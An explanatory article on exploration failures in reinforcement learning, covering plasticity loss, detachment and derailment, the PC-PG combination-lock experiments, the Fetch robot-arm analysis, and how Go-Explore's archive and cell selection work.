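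Juliani and Ash tested PPO agents on a small grid where the agent collects blue jewels and avoids red ones. In one version, each of ten training rounds introduced 100 new layouts from the same distribution. An agent that kept its weights between rounds did worse than one that started each round with fresh weights, even though the task stayed the same and earlier practice should have helped. Larger weights and more dead units correlated with worse results, but Juliani and Ash note that this does not establish a cause.

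Some remedies developed for off-policy agents failed in these tests, and one, plasticity injection, did worse than no remedy. Methods that keep pulling the weights back toward their starting distribution worked better. One of them multiplies every weight by 1 − β after each training step and adds β times a new random weight. On the grid, β was one in a million, so a weight loses half of its old value over about 690,000 steps. This is slow enough for the network to keep what it has learned.

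Measuring plasticity directly requires a separate test. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) tests how quickly the current network can learn small random changes to its own outputs. The target for each input is the network's present output plus the sine of a random angle, so the average squared error starts at 0.5 at any stage of training. Plasticity is the share of that error that a fixed number of training steps removes. For example, if the error drops from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8.

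In simulated robot tasks with noisy sensors or actions, periodically resetting the agents' networks helped on the two harder tasks, and it helped more as sensor noise increased. On easier tasks, noise sometimes preserved plasticity, the network's ability to keep learning. In the most difficult settings, the main failure was diverging value estimates rather than lost plasticity. So when a network stops improving under a changing reward, it may have lost plasticity or its value estimates may have diverged, and the learning curve alone does not distinguish the two.

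### Tests with curiosity rewards

*Plasticine* (2025), a benchmark for research on plasticity loss, starts from the premise that plasticity loss gets worse as the environment becomes more nonstationary. If so, a reward that changes throughout training should make it worse too. Much of the case that curiosity rewards worsen plasticity loss rests on this inference, and only a few experiments come close to testing it.

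In an experiment on Montezuma's Revenge, Juliani and Ash took RND agents with the original settings and added one of two methods that keep the weights near their starting distribution. Over twenty runs, agents with either method scored higher than plain RND agents. Their explanation is that the agent sees only the room it is in, so its inputs keep changing as it gets further. But the RND bonus fades over the same period, and they ran no version with new rooms and a constant bonus. The experiment therefore shows that a curiosity-driven agent can suffer from plasticity loss, but not how much of that loss the fading reward causes.

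The closest test is in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026). Its agent, DEVOTE, measures novelty much as RND does. A network is trained to cancel the output of a fixed random network on the states and actions the agent has tried, and the remainder is the novelty signal. Another network passes this signal back from each state to the ones before it, and a separate exploration policy seeks out states where it is high. Both this second trained network and the policy have to follow a target that shrinks wherever the agent has been.

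In a U-shaped maze with no task reward, the share of dormant neurons (units with almost no activity) grew during training, and the exploration policy eventually stalled. Diaz-Bone and colleagues then applied soft resets only to the two networks that depend on novelty, moving their weights partway toward new random values at fixed intervals. Stronger resets kept the dormant share down and let the agent reach more of the maze. In a larger spiral maze, removing the resets hurt performance more than removing any other component. Resets mattered less in Cheetah, a simulated running task, where the main difficulty was producing a useful novelty signal.

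Diaz-Bone and colleagues conclude that an agent needs plasticity to keep exploring. Their results make this plausible for mazes where the frontier keeps moving, but a soft reset also makes the exploration policy more random for a while, which could explain some of the extra coverage. Comparing soft resets with equally strong random disturbances that leave dormant neurons dormant would help separate the two effects.

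*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studies how the amount of randomness in a PPO agent's actions affects plasticity. Random actions are a different kind of exploration from the kind a curiosity reward encourages.

Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, asks whether continued training can erase an agent's habit of using what it has found out. His agents saw a signal at the start of each episode indicating which of two actions would be correct at the end. He first trained them with both cases equally common, until their final choice depended almost entirely on the signal. They scored above 1.9 on a scale from 0 (the signal makes no difference) to 2 (it decides the choice completely). He then continued training with one case more common than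 the other. With a 60:40 split the score stayed at about 1.94, but with 98:2 it fell to 1.37 on average. Reward on the common case stayed close to the maximum, so the loss did not show in the usual performance figures. The score fell by about as much in networks with four times as many units.

Galozy suggests that exploration could erode in the same way. Once novelty adds little to the reward, training may gradually erase the distinctions in the network that exploration relied on. He offers this as one possible explanation for exploration that fades over time and doesn't claim it always happens. None of his experiments used a curiosity reward.

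## What is detachment, and when does it happen?

An agent that stops visiting a promising place to explore from can lose it, because its network can forget how to get there and the curiosity reward along the route may by then be mostly used up. The Uber AI Labs team that built Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores the places it has reached and goes back to them, named this failure "detachment". *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) describes it as algorithms forgetting promising areas and never returning to see whether those areas lead to new states.

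### Two definitions

In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) say that detachment occurs when an agent that follows a curiosity reward becomes separated from the frontiers where the reward is still high. They assume that a curiosity reward is nearly always a "consumable resource", which each visit partly uses up.

Two years later, the same team's *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) defined detachment more broadly as "losing track of interesting areas to explore from". An area is interesting if there is evidence, such as a low number of visits, that it could lead to new parts of the environment. The algorithm loses track of an area if it stops trying to go there before exploring it thoroughly.

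The 2021 definition also covers agents with no curiosity reward. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, detachment is "almost guaranteed" for an algorithm that only maximizes its expected return. Unless the task reward leads it toward the underexplored area, the algorithm will leave that area for one with more reward.

An agent is not detached if it leaves a frontier and later returns, or if it has already seen everything within reach. To apply the definition, an observer has to know that something unexplored lay beyond the frontier, which is easy in a maze with a map and much harder in a large game.

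Other papers use "detachment" loosely. *BeBold* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduces detachment and derailment together, as an agent getting trapped in one long corridor and failing to try others. *Collaborative Training of Heterogeneous Reinforcement Learning Agents in Environments with Sparse Rewards* (2022) treats the two as a single "detachment-derailment problem". *Curiosity-driven Exploration in Sparse-reward Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes derailment to the reward's preference for rarely visited states, which is closer to the usual explanation of detachment. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because a detached agent no longer heads for the frontier, while a derailed agent heads for it and fails to arrive.

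### The two mazes

The standard example appears in the 2018 announcement and in both papers. An agent starts every episode between the entrances of two mazes. By chance it explores the West maze first, and the curiosity reward draws it further in until the agent can cross about half of the maze, which is where the frontier now is.

The learning algorithm adds some randomness to the agent's actions or to its network's weights, so at some point the agent wanders into the East maze. Every cell there is new and gives the full reward. Training reinforces the actions that led to this reward, and the agent goes on to explore the entire East maze.

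Half of the West maze is still unexplored, but the agent has no stored record of the frontier there, and its network has probably lost the route through catastrophic forgetting. The agent has already collected most of the reward in the cells leading to the frontier, so it has little incentive to go back. If it has also used up the reward near its current route, it has no reward to learn from and exploration stalls.

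Ecoffet and colleagues expect detachment to be worst when there are several frontiers, because the agent can then stay away from one long enough to forget how to get back to it. Aubret and colleagues attribute detachment to a distant curiosity reward combined with catastrophic forgetting. A Q-value that depends on a distant reward is hard to keep correct while the agent isn't visiting the area.

### Is the spent path to blame?

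In the two-maze story, the agent doesn't go back because it has forgotten the West frontier and the path there no longer gives a curiosity reward. Some arithmetic suggests that forgetting is the main cause.

Suppose a used-up cell still gives a bonus of 0.1, as 1/√N does after a hundred visits, and the frontier is worth 1. With γ = 0.9 and five used-up cells on the way west, the path contributes 0.41 and the discounted frontier contributes 0.59, so going west is worth 1.00. Going east leads through ten used-up cells and then to nothing, which is worth 0.65. An agent with accurate values would therefore go west. It would do so even if used-up cells gave no bonus, because the Bellman equation carries the frontier's value back along the path regardless of the rewards on it. West would then be worth 0.59 and east zero.

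Distance changes this. The table compares the mazes when each has a longer stretch of used-up cells.

| Discount factor γ | Used-up cells, west / east | Value of going west | Value of going east | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 / 10 | 1.000 | 0.651 | 0.349 |
| 0.9 | 50 / 50 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 50 / 50 | 4.555 | 3.950 | 0.605 |

In the first row, the agent would choose the wrong maze only if its estimate for the West maze were wrong by about a third. In the second row, an error of half a percent is enough, and the lag in value estimates alone can easily produce one. The agent hasn't forgotten the frontier, but after 50 steps of discounting, the frontier adds only 0.005 to the value of going west. A higher discount factor restores the difference, but it also enlarges the errors that a fading reward causes.

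This comparison assumes that the agent checks its value estimates for both directions at the start of each episode, as DQN-type agents do. A PPO agent samples its action from its policy and learns only about the actions it has taken. If its probability of turning west has fallen to one in ten thousand, it almost never gathers evidence that west would be better, and even a perfect value estimate for the West maze would barely affect its behaviour.

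Used-up rewards along a path matter more once the agent has forgotten the way. Suppose that each cell on the route offers four actions and only one leads on. On the first trip, each new cell gave a fresh reward, so the agent could learn the route cell by cell, in about four tries each. On the second trip, the cells give no more reward than any other place where it is used up. An agent that moves at random gets through five cells once in 1,024 attempts on average, and through 50 cells effectively never. Ecoffet and colleagues give no numbers but conclude that if the agent needed the curiosity reward to find the frontier the first time, it will fail to find it again without that reward.

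An agent is most at risk of losing a frontier when it lies far from the start, when reaching it takes precise actions, and when the agent spends a long time elsewhere. A frontier a few easy steps from the start is fairly safe, because random actions will lead the agent back to it.

### Losing a frontier without forgetting it

The arithmetic above assumed that the agent had the correct value for the frontier, 1. Agents often don't, because an ordinary learned value function has no reliable estimate for a cell the agent has never entered.

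Zhang and colleagues analyse detachment with several corridors that all begin at the agent's starting point. The agent learns by Q-learning (repeated Bellman updates of its Q-values) and receives a bonus of 1/N each time it visits a cell, where N is the cell's visit count. Suppose it briefly explores the first few cells of one corridor and then happens to start on another. The first corridor then seems shorter than the second and gives smaller bonuses, so the agent stays away from it for a long time.

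For example, suppose the agent has visited the first three cells of corridor A ten times each and never gone further. With γ = 0.9, those cells are worth 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.271. Corridor B has 20 cells, and after N visits to each it is worth about 8.78/N. The agent must run all of corridor B 33 times before corridor A looks better. Corridor A may have a hundred more cells, but they don't affect the comparison because the agent has no estimate of their value.

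This agent eventually goes back because its values are up to date and it has forgotten nothing. A deep network could forget during the same delay. Zhang and colleagues also argue that if two corridors are long, the policy may train on them for so long that it forgets how to enter any others. When the reward in one runs low, the other becomes attractive again by comparison, so the agent alternates between them and leaves a third corridor unexplored.

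Another variant of detachment needs only one frontier. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that an agent can use up the reward at a frontier without ever taking the action that leads beyond it. For example, if a door opens only when the agent pulls a lever next to it, a bonus for visiting the state in front of the door shrinks with every visit, whether or not the agent pulls the lever. Strehl and Littman's bonus would avoid this problem in so simple a case, because it counts each action in each state separately, so an untried action keeps its full bonus. It helps less when opening the door takes a sequence of ten actions, each of which the agent has tried many times in other combinations.

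### Buffers, regrowing rewards and parallel copies

A replay buffer delays the forgetting as long as it holds steps from the West maze. Ecoffet and colleagues agree that a buffer could prevent detachment in theory, but they argue that it would have to be very large to keep the data until the agent needed it, and that very large buffers make training unstable in other ways.

An example shows why the buffer must be large. Suppose it holds the latest million steps and the agent spent 200,000 steps in the West maze before turning east. After 800,000 steps in the East, the buffer is full and the West steps begin to drop out. After a million, they are gone. RND trained for about two billion frames to reach its Montezuma's Revenge score, so an agent in a run of that length could easily stay away for more than a million steps. Stale bonuses in the buffer may help by accident, because they draw the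 agent back along the West path, but they also draw it back to every other exhausted place. Ecoffet and colleagues did not test buffers of different sizes, so their argument is a reason to doubt this remedy but does not rule it out.

Another option is to let the reward grow back. In 1990, Richard Sutton's Dyna-Q+ agent used a bonus that increased with the time since the agent last visited a state. Ecoffet and colleagues object that the agent could follow the renewed reward to the frontier, drift away again, and repeat the cycle endlessly. That is a worst case. An agent with a 10% chance of getting past the frontier in each cycle would have about a 90% chance of doing so within 22 cycles. However, it would have to relearn the route in every cycle, which could take a very long time in a large game.

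Running many copies of the agent in parallel doesn't guarantee that some copy always visits each frontier, because the copies usually share one policy, and when that policy turns east nearly all of them do. With 128 copies and a policy that still goes west 1% of the time, the chance that at least one copy enters the West maze in a given round of episodes is 72%. If the policy goes west 0.01% of the time, the chance is about 1%. One pass by all 128 copies also cuts a shared 1/√N bonus from 1 to 0.09. Parallel copies would protect against detachment much better if each had its own policy, though they might still need a way to share what they find. *Collaborative Training of Heterogeneous Reinforcement Learning Agents in Environments with Sparse Rewards*, which describes training several agents together, still reports that an agent with a curiosity reward finds it hard to return to a promising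 state it has already visited.

### The evidence from a combination lock

Detachment is a widely used term, but there is little controlled evidence for it. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed it as a hypothesis and called their two-maze example hypothetical. They noted that the best curiosity-driven agents averaged about 11,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge and never scored above zero on Pitfall!, and suggested that detachment and derailment were major reasons. Low scores alone can't establish that, because lagging value estimates or lost plasticity would also lower them.

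*PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020) tests this more directly. Its environment resembles the two mazes, except that each maze is a combination lock. The agent's first action sends it into one of two chains of H levels. At every level, one of the ten actions leads to the next level and the other nine lead to a dead state that the agent cannot leave. Moving to the next level gives a reward of −1/H and the dead state gives 0, so an agent that follows the task reward alone learns to enter the dead state early. One chain ends in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2, and the agent cannot tell which is which before reaching the end. An agent that picks actions at random reaches the end of a chain with probability 10^(−H).

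The table gives the share of 20 runs in which each method found the better reward.

| Method | H = 2 | H = 5 | H = 10 | H = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with an RND bonus | 75% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| PC-PG | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The RND bonus kept PPO from learning to fail early, and the agent typically reached the end of one chain. Agarwal and colleagues also recorded which states the agent visited during one training run. The agent mastered one chain, its policy quickly became almost deterministic, and it stopped exploring the other chain.

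The success rates fit this account. If every run mastered one chain, picked by chance, and never went back for the other, about half would find the reward of 5. In the three longer versions, 29 of the 60 runs did. The share would have been well above half if agents that finished the poorer chain had often gone back and mastered the other. At H = 2 it was 75%, perhaps because the short locks are easy enough that random actions open one of them once in a hundred tries. But 20 runs are too few to put much weight on the difference between 75% and 50%.

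The test has a weakness as evidence about curiosity rewards, because both chains end in a task reward. An agent that has reached the reward of 2 earns about 1 per episode after penalties, which it would have to give up while learning the other chain. It may keep to its current chain because the task reward outweighs the remaining curiosity reward, even if it could still reach the other one. That counts as detachment under the broader 2021 definition, but it differs from the case in which a curious agent uses up the curiosity reward in one maze and cannot get back to the other. Removing both task rewards would distinguish the two cases.

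### Keeping the old policies

PC-PG stands for Policy Cover-Policy Gradient. The policy cover is a set of all the policies that the algorithm has trained so far, and the algorithm adds to it in rounds. It starts with a policy that acts at random. In each round it then goes through these steps:

1. It runs the newest policy, records the states and actions that it visits, and adds them to the records of the earlier policies.
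2. It computes a bonus that is high for states and actions that the whole set rarely reaches. When there are few enough states to list, this amounts to a bonus for low visit counts.
3. It trains a new policy on the task reward plus this bonus. To choose where a training run starts, it picks a policy from the set, lets that policy act for a random number of steps, and then hands control to the new policy.
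4. It adds the new policy to the set.

Suppose an early policy got three levels into the second lock, and all later policies went down the first. The early policy's network is no longer trained, so its behavior doesn't change. PC-PG can run it again to reach level three, then let the new policy explore from there. Finding the right action for the next level takes about ten tries, compared with ten thousand for random actions from the start. This works even if no reward remains on the way to level three. The bonus also draws the new policy toward the second lock, because the earlier policies together have covered the first lock and barely explored the second.

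The bonus stays fixed while each new policy trains, so PC-PG also avoids some of the problems of a moving target. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with a number of samples that grows only polynomially, if the environment has a small number of states or if its rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The proof assumes that the agent can return to the start at any time, and it doesn't cover the neural networks used in the experiments. Storing the old policies takes memory, and running them uses up steps in the environment. In the experiments, the algorithm therefore weighted the policies to cover as many different states as possible, which let it drop redundant ones.

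PC-PG's perfect record on the locks does not show how much keeping old policies helped, because its bonus also differed from RND's. PC-PG used a different formula, computed on a simple encoding of the lock, the level and the time step. A cleaner comparison would give PPO the PC-PG bonus without the set of policies.

Agarwal and colleagues also ran a test without any task reward, which is closer to the original two-maze example. Agents explored mazes from images for 10 million steps. Plain PPO, which had no reward to learn from, covered a roughly constant share of the maze. The RND agent covered somewhat more, and PC-PG quickly reached a much larger share than either. Different policies in PC-PG's set covered different parts of the maze, as one would expect if the set were preserving frontiers that a single policy would lose. However, Agarwal and colleagues did not track whether the RND agent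 had reached particular frontiers and then abandoned them, so the gap could also come from a better bonus in PC-PG or from slower exploration by the RND policy.

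## What is derailment, and how was it detected?

Ecoffet and colleagues use "derailment" to mean that an agent's own random exploration keeps it from getting back to a state it has reached before. This can happen even when the agent remembers a frontier, values it correctly and heads for it. In the two-maze example, a derailed agent would still turn west in every episode but would rarely get as far as the halfway point.

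### Two layers of exploration

A curious agent explores on two levels, with a curiosity reward on top of basic randomness. The randomness can come from ε-greedy's random actions, or from noise added to the chosen action or the network's weights. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, the agent relies on the randomness to discover new states and on the curiosity reward to return to them.

Suppose an agent lands on a new ledge by a chance jump, and the curiosity reward draws its policy back there in later episodes. Most algorithms add as much random noise to the agent's actions on a familiar route as in a new room, so some of these random actions throw it off the route before it reaches the ledge. This happens more often when the route is longer or needs more precise actions.

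Designers can avoid this by reducing the noise until the agent arrives reliably, but the agent then hardly explores when it gets there. Ecoffet and colleagues (2021) count this weak exploration as part of the same problem, so derailment can occur even if the agent always reaches its target.

Randomness in the environment can also stop an agent from returning to an earlier state, but this does not count as derailment. Atari tests usually include "sticky actions", where the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it just chose on 25% of steps. A policy can learn to leave a margin for these repeats, but reducing the agent's own exploration would not remove them.

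### How quickly the odds fall

Suppose each step carries a chance ε of a deviation that ruins the attempt, independently of the other steps. A path of L steps then succeeds with probability

(1 − ε)^L

The table sets this against the amount of exploration the agent does after arriving, if every deviation is a random action.

| Chance of a deviation per step (ε) | Completes 100 steps | Completes 500 steps | Average number of random actions in the next 20 steps |
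|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% | 61% | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.7% | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | practically never | 1 |

The formula does not account for recovery from a wrong action. It fits an environment like the chain in *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018), where one of the two actions in each state moves the agent a step forward and the other ends the episode. Even there, half of all random actions are correct, so an ε-greedy agent that acts at random on 1% of steps takes the wrong action on only 0.5% of them and completes 100 steps 61% of the time.

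Mistakes are easier to recover from in most environments than in this chain. After a wrong turn in an open maze, the agent can walk back and lose only a little time. The risk of derailment therefore depends mostly on how many steps along the route allow no mistake, such as a jump over a pit. If only one step in ten on a 500-step route is like this, an agent with ε = 0.01 arrives about 60% of the time, compared with 0.7% if every step is. Noise in the weights needs a different calculation, because one disturbance can last a whole episode.

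### Why no single noise level works

If any random action on a path of L steps makes the agent fail, then to complete the path at least half the time, its chance of acting randomly at each step, ε, must be below about 0.69/L. That limit is 0.7% for 100 steps and 0.14% for 500. At those rates, the chance of taking even one random action in the 20 steps after arriving is 13% and 3%, respectively. The further the frontier is from the start, the less the agent can explore once it gets there.

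Even the best fixed ε is a poor compromise. Suppose the next discovery is 100 steps away, any random action on the way ruins the trip, and the agent must take one random action on arrival because the policy's own choice there is wrong. The chance of arriving and then acting at random is (1 − ε)^100 × ε, which peaks at only 0.37%, when ε ≈ 0.01. An agent that made the trip without noise and then acted at random would do both every time, about 270 times as often. If the discovery takes five random actions in a row, the best fixed ε is about 0.05, and the chance is about two in a billion.

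These figures overstate the problem if what the policy has learned generalizes to new states. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* notes that when the correct action in the chain is the same in every state, a neural network can easily exploit the pattern. An agent that does so can get past its frontier without taking any random actions.

A common alternative is to anneal ε, starting high and lowering it during training. Ecoffet and colleagues object that the agent can't reach a distant state that requires precise actions until ε is low, and by then it explores little when it arrives. Suppose ε falls steadily from 1 to 0.01. The agent completes ten unforgiving steps at least one time in ten once ε is down to about 0.2, which leaves plenty of noise for exploring nearby frontiers. For 100 unforgiving steps, it reaches the same success rate only in the last 1.3% of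 the schedule, when about one action in 44 is random.

PPO and similar algorithms don't need a separate ε, because they sample each action from the policy's own probabilities. Ecoffet and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, though in principle such a policy could become nearly certain along a familiar route and stay undecided in new places. Image classifiers are often overconfident about pictures unlike any in their training data, and Ecoffet and colleagues expect trained policies to be just as overconfident in states they have never seen, so the agent would explore too little in the places where it most needs to.

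Designers usually counter this with an entropy bonus, which adds the entropy of the policy's choice of action, multiplied by a weight w, to the training objective. The same weight applies along the whole path, so a large w makes the agent stray on the way, while a small w leaves too little randomness in its actions once it arrives.

A fading curiosity reward can make this worse. For fixed action values, the policy that maximizes expected value plus w times entropy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(value/w). Suppose one of four actions leads on to the frontier and is worth 1 more than the other three. With w = 0.175, the policy picks it 99% of the time. If the frontier's reward fades until the difference is only 0.1, the same policy picks it 37% of the time, and the chance of getting five such steps right in a row is 0.7%. Entropy weights in practice can be much smaller,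 so the difference would have to shrink much further to have this effect. Ecoffet and colleagues, for example, used 0.00001 and 0.0001 in their own PPO runs.

Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that an agent should explore little in well-known areas and a lot in unknown ones. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) described a method with a similar split before the term "derailment" existed. Its agent stores actions for the states it knows and, at its most cautious setting, repeats them there without added noise. The aim was safety, but the paper's car-parking task shows a similar trade-off. Somewhat more noise in the car's actuators took the agent beyond the states it knew and let it find new ways into the garage, while higher noise led to collisions in every episode.

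### The robot-arm test

Ecoffet and colleagues looked for derailment in a simulation of the Fetch robot, whose arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of which were behind latched doors. The agent received a task reward only when the object was on the target shelf. It controlled all nine joints independently over their full range, whereas roboticists often restrict an arm's range of motion to make grasping easier.

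Plain PPO found no reward in 20 runs of a billion frames each, five per shelf. The more important comparison gave PPO a curiosity reward of 1/√n, where n is the number of episodes in which the agent has entered a given cell. Each cell combined:

- the position of the gripper, on a grid of half-metre cubes
- whether the gripper was touching the object on one side or grasping it on both
- whether the object was on the target shelf
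- for the shelves with doors, the positions of the door and its latch

This agent found no task reward either, in ten runs per shelf of two billion frames each. (The preprint's main text gives one billion frames, but its methods section and the published paper give two.) It reached only a fraction of the cells that Go-Explore, using the same cells, found in a hundredth of the frames.

To find out where the curious agent got stuck, Ecoffet and colleagues examined the visit counts of 20 runs, five per shelf. They divided the start of the task into touching the object with one side of the gripper, grasping it with both, and lifting it. All 20 runs discovered touching and grasping. In 18 of them, the count for grasping was at most a tenth of the count for touching. Of the remaining two, one never discovered lifting, and in the other the count for lifting was less than a tenth of the count for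 grasping. Most of the cells the agent never found require grasping and lifting the object.

With a bonus of 1/√n, a cell with a tenth of the visits gives about 3.2 times as much reward per visit. The grasping cells often had some of the lowest counts of any cells the agent had found, so they gave some of the highest rewards. The agent therefore had a strong incentive to return to them, but it seldom did. Ecoffet and colleagues take this as evidence that random exploration kept disrupting the grasp, though they use cautious wording, with "possible derailment" in the analysis and "evidence suggests" in the published paper.

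The explanation is plausible for an arm like this. A PPO policy for continuous control typically outputs an average and a spread for each motor command and samples the command from them, so every joint adds its own noise. If each of nine joints has a 1% chance per step of spoiling a grasp that takes ten steps, the grasp succeeds only 40% of the time. The real chances are unknown, and the agent can correct some errors, but having many joints makes a short sequence as likely to fail as a much longer one with fewer joints.

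### Do the counts prove derailment?

The counts show that the agent seldom grasped the object, but not why. A skill that is simply hard to learn would produce the same pattern. Grasping is notoriously difficult in robotics, and the agent may have managed it only by accident, without learning a policy that could repeat it. In that case, removing the noise would have made no difference.

Two features of the experiment make this a serious alternative. The cells are so coarse that the gripper can go from a one-sided touch to a full grasp without entering any cell in between, so getting closer to a grasp earns no extra curiosity reward. Because PPO keeps no old data, a grasp that happens once in thousands of episodes affects the policy only briefly.

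The fading reward may have contributed to the failure, along with noise. If the agent has touched the object in 10,000 episodes and grasped it in 1,000, the bonuses are 0.01 and 0.032. The grasping bonus is about three times as large, but both are small compared with the bonus of 1 for a new cell. Lagging value estimates could also keep the difference from affecting the policy.

The counts are also totals over a whole run, so an agent that learned to grasp reliably only late in training could have the same counts as one that never did. If an agent touched the object in a million episodes and grasped it in half of the last 100,000, its grasp count would still be only a twentieth of its touch count. Late learning is unlikely to explain the result, because Ecoffet and colleagues report that the curious agent never learned to grasp reliably, but success rates over time would have been more informative.

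The success of Go-Explore on the same task does not settle the question either, because Go-Explore returned to a grasp by restoring a saved simulator state. This removed the noise on the way back, but also the need to learn how to grasp.

### An experiment that would separate the two

The simplest test is to freeze the curious agent's policy at regular intervals and run it with and without its noise. For the robot arm, running without noise means using the policy's average motor command instead of sampling around it. If the frozen policy grasped the object in 60% of episodes without noise and 5% with it, the noise would be causing the drop. If it succeeded in only 5% either way, the agent probably had not learned the skill.

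Many experiments already switch exploration off for evaluation. For example, *Hindsight Experience Replay Improves Reinforcement Learning for Control* trained a simulated human arm with random actions on 30% of steps and evaluated it with none, to mimic real-world conditions better. A derailment test would only have to report the same network's scores with and without exploration.

A large improvement when the noise is removed would be strong evidence for derailment, but the lack of one would be weaker evidence against it. A policy trained with noise can come to depend on it. For example, if the policy has learned to reach around an obstacle on either the left or the right, its average command may go straight into the obstacle. Noise can also prevent learning, because an agent that keeps losing its grip gets few good examples to learn from. In both cases, removing the noise would not produce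 a large improvement, even though noise caused the failure.

Intervening during training would therefore be more convincing. One group of agents would train as before. A second group would use the same network, cells and curiosity reward, but would add noise to its actions only after reaching the least-visited cell on its route. PPO learns by comparing the results of different sampled actions, so it would have to leave the noise-free steps out of its policy updates. If the second group grasped the object far more often, noise on the way back would be the likely cause of the first group's failures. A third group could start its episodes with the gripper already touching the object and explore with the usual noise. If that group also failed to learn a reliable grasp, the problem would have to lie in the grasp itself rather than the long approach.

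### How derailment differs from detachment

The noise-off test would also help distinguish derailment from detachment. A derailed agent that has learned the route should start reaching the end of it as soon as the noise stops, while a detached agent would still go elsewhere. The robot arm is not a standard case of detachment, since the agent kept touching the object and failed at the next step.

Aubret and colleagues also argue that detachment is a reason to use hierarchical exploration, in which an agent learns reusable skills and chooses among them, while derailment is a reason to use frontier-based exploration, in which the agent travels to the area deterministically before it starts to explore.

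Derailment can lead to detachment, though, because noise lowers the value the agent places on a distant frontier. Suppose a frontier with a reward of 1 lies 500 steps away, any wrong action on the way ruins the trip, and γ = 0.999. An agent that always arrives values the trip at 0.61 at the start. An on-policy agent such as PPO estimates the value of its own behaviour, noise included, so with ε = 0.01 its estimate should settle near 0.004. It will then value almost any nearby reward more, and once its policy has turned to that reward, it can forget the route to the frontier.

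DQN-type agents should react differently, because their Bellman updates assume that the agent will take the action with the highest estimated value at every later step. Their estimate for the frontier therefore leaves out the noise and can stay near 0.61, so the agent may repeatedly set out for the frontier and fail to reach it.

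## How does Go-Explore avoid both, and what do its results prove?

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has reached and how to return to each, and it explores only after returning to one of them. The archive guards against detachment because a saved state stays available however long the algorithm spends elsewhere. Returning without random exploration guards against derailment. Ecoffet and colleagues trace the idea of listing known states back at least to E³, an algorithm for environments small enough to list every state. Go-Explore adapts the idea to video games, which have too many states to list.

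### One round of the algorithm

The archive starts with a single entry, the start of the game. Each round then has five steps:

1. Pick an entry at random, with better odds for the more promising ones.
2. Return to that state.
3. Explore from there, usually with random actions.
4. Assign every state along the way to a cell, a group of similar states that the algorithm treats as one.
5. Add an entry for each new cell, and update the entry for a known cell if the new route to it is better.

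An entry contains the actions that led to the cell, a saved copy of the simulator's state, the score on arrival and the length of the route. A new route is better if it scores higher, or gets the same score in fewer steps. On Pitfall!, the score kept rising for about a billion frames after the algorithm stopped finding new cells, because it went on replacing low-scoring routes with higher-scoring ones.

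The simplest way to return is to load the saved copy of the simulator's state. The trip then takes no steps and cannot fail.

In the Atari games, exploration consists of 100 random actions, about seven seconds of play. At each step the algorithm repeats its previous action 95% of the time, so it changes action about five times and tends to keep moving in one direction. This phase uses no neural network. The simulated robot arm takes 30 random actions, with a 90% chance of repeating the previous one at each step.

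The 2021 paper gives each cell a selection weight of

W = 1/√(C + 1)

where C is the number of bursts that have passed through the cell. The chance of picking a cell is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. This is nearly the same formula as a count bonus, but the algorithm uses it differently. A curious agent has to learn from the bonus, so a change in the counts affects its behaviour only after its value estimates and policy have caught up. Go-Explore recomputes the weights and draws the next cell from them directly, so it has no old estimates to correct. No weight ever reaches zero either, so every cell keeps some chance of selection.

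### What counts as a new place

If every frame were its own cell, the archive would fill up with near-duplicates. If the cells were too broad, new places would look like old ones and the algorithm would not save them.

For games, the general-purpose method shrinks the screen. It converts the frame to greyscale, reduces it to a small grid, and rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels, and two frames that come out identical belong to the same cell. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues used a fixed grid of 11 × 8 pixels with eight brightness levels, which they had found by trying many settings on Montezuma's Revenge. By 2021 the algorithm chose the width, height and number of levels itself and revised them as it went along. It tests each candidate setting on a sample of up to 10,000 recent frames and scores it as

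H / √( |n/T − 1| + 1 )

Here n is the number of cells the setting produces from the sample, and T is the number the designers want. H measures how evenly the frames spread over the cells. It is 1 for an even spread, and 0.47 if one of two cells gets 90% of the frames. A setting that produces exactly T cells scores H, and one that produces four times as many scores half of H.

Go-Explore can instead build cells from domain knowledge, meaning facts that a person considers relevant to exploring a particular game. For Pitfall!, these are the room number and the character's rough position. For Montezuma's Revenge, they also include the level, the keys the character holds, and the rooms those keys came from. Small hand-written programs read these facts from the screen.

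Domain knowledge can also improve the choice of cells. On Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore gives extra weight to cells with an unvisited neighbour to the left or right, and to the cell with the most keys at each location. It then multiplies a cell's total weight by 0.1 for each level the cell is behind the furthest level reached. Cells from earlier levels stay in the archive in case a better route through those levels turns up.

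### Four rounds in a small maze

Suppose one corridor leads west from the start S through cells W1 to W6, and another leads east through E1 to E3, where it ends. Each burst of exploration lasts three moves and counts as a visit to the cell where it begins.

| Round | Returns to | Moves | New cells | Chance of picking W3 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | west, west, west | W1, W2, W3 | 25% |
| 2 | S | east, east, west | E1, E2 | 17% |
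| 3 | E2 | east, into the wall, west | E3 | 15% |
| 4 | W3 | west, west, west | W4, W5, W6 | 9% |

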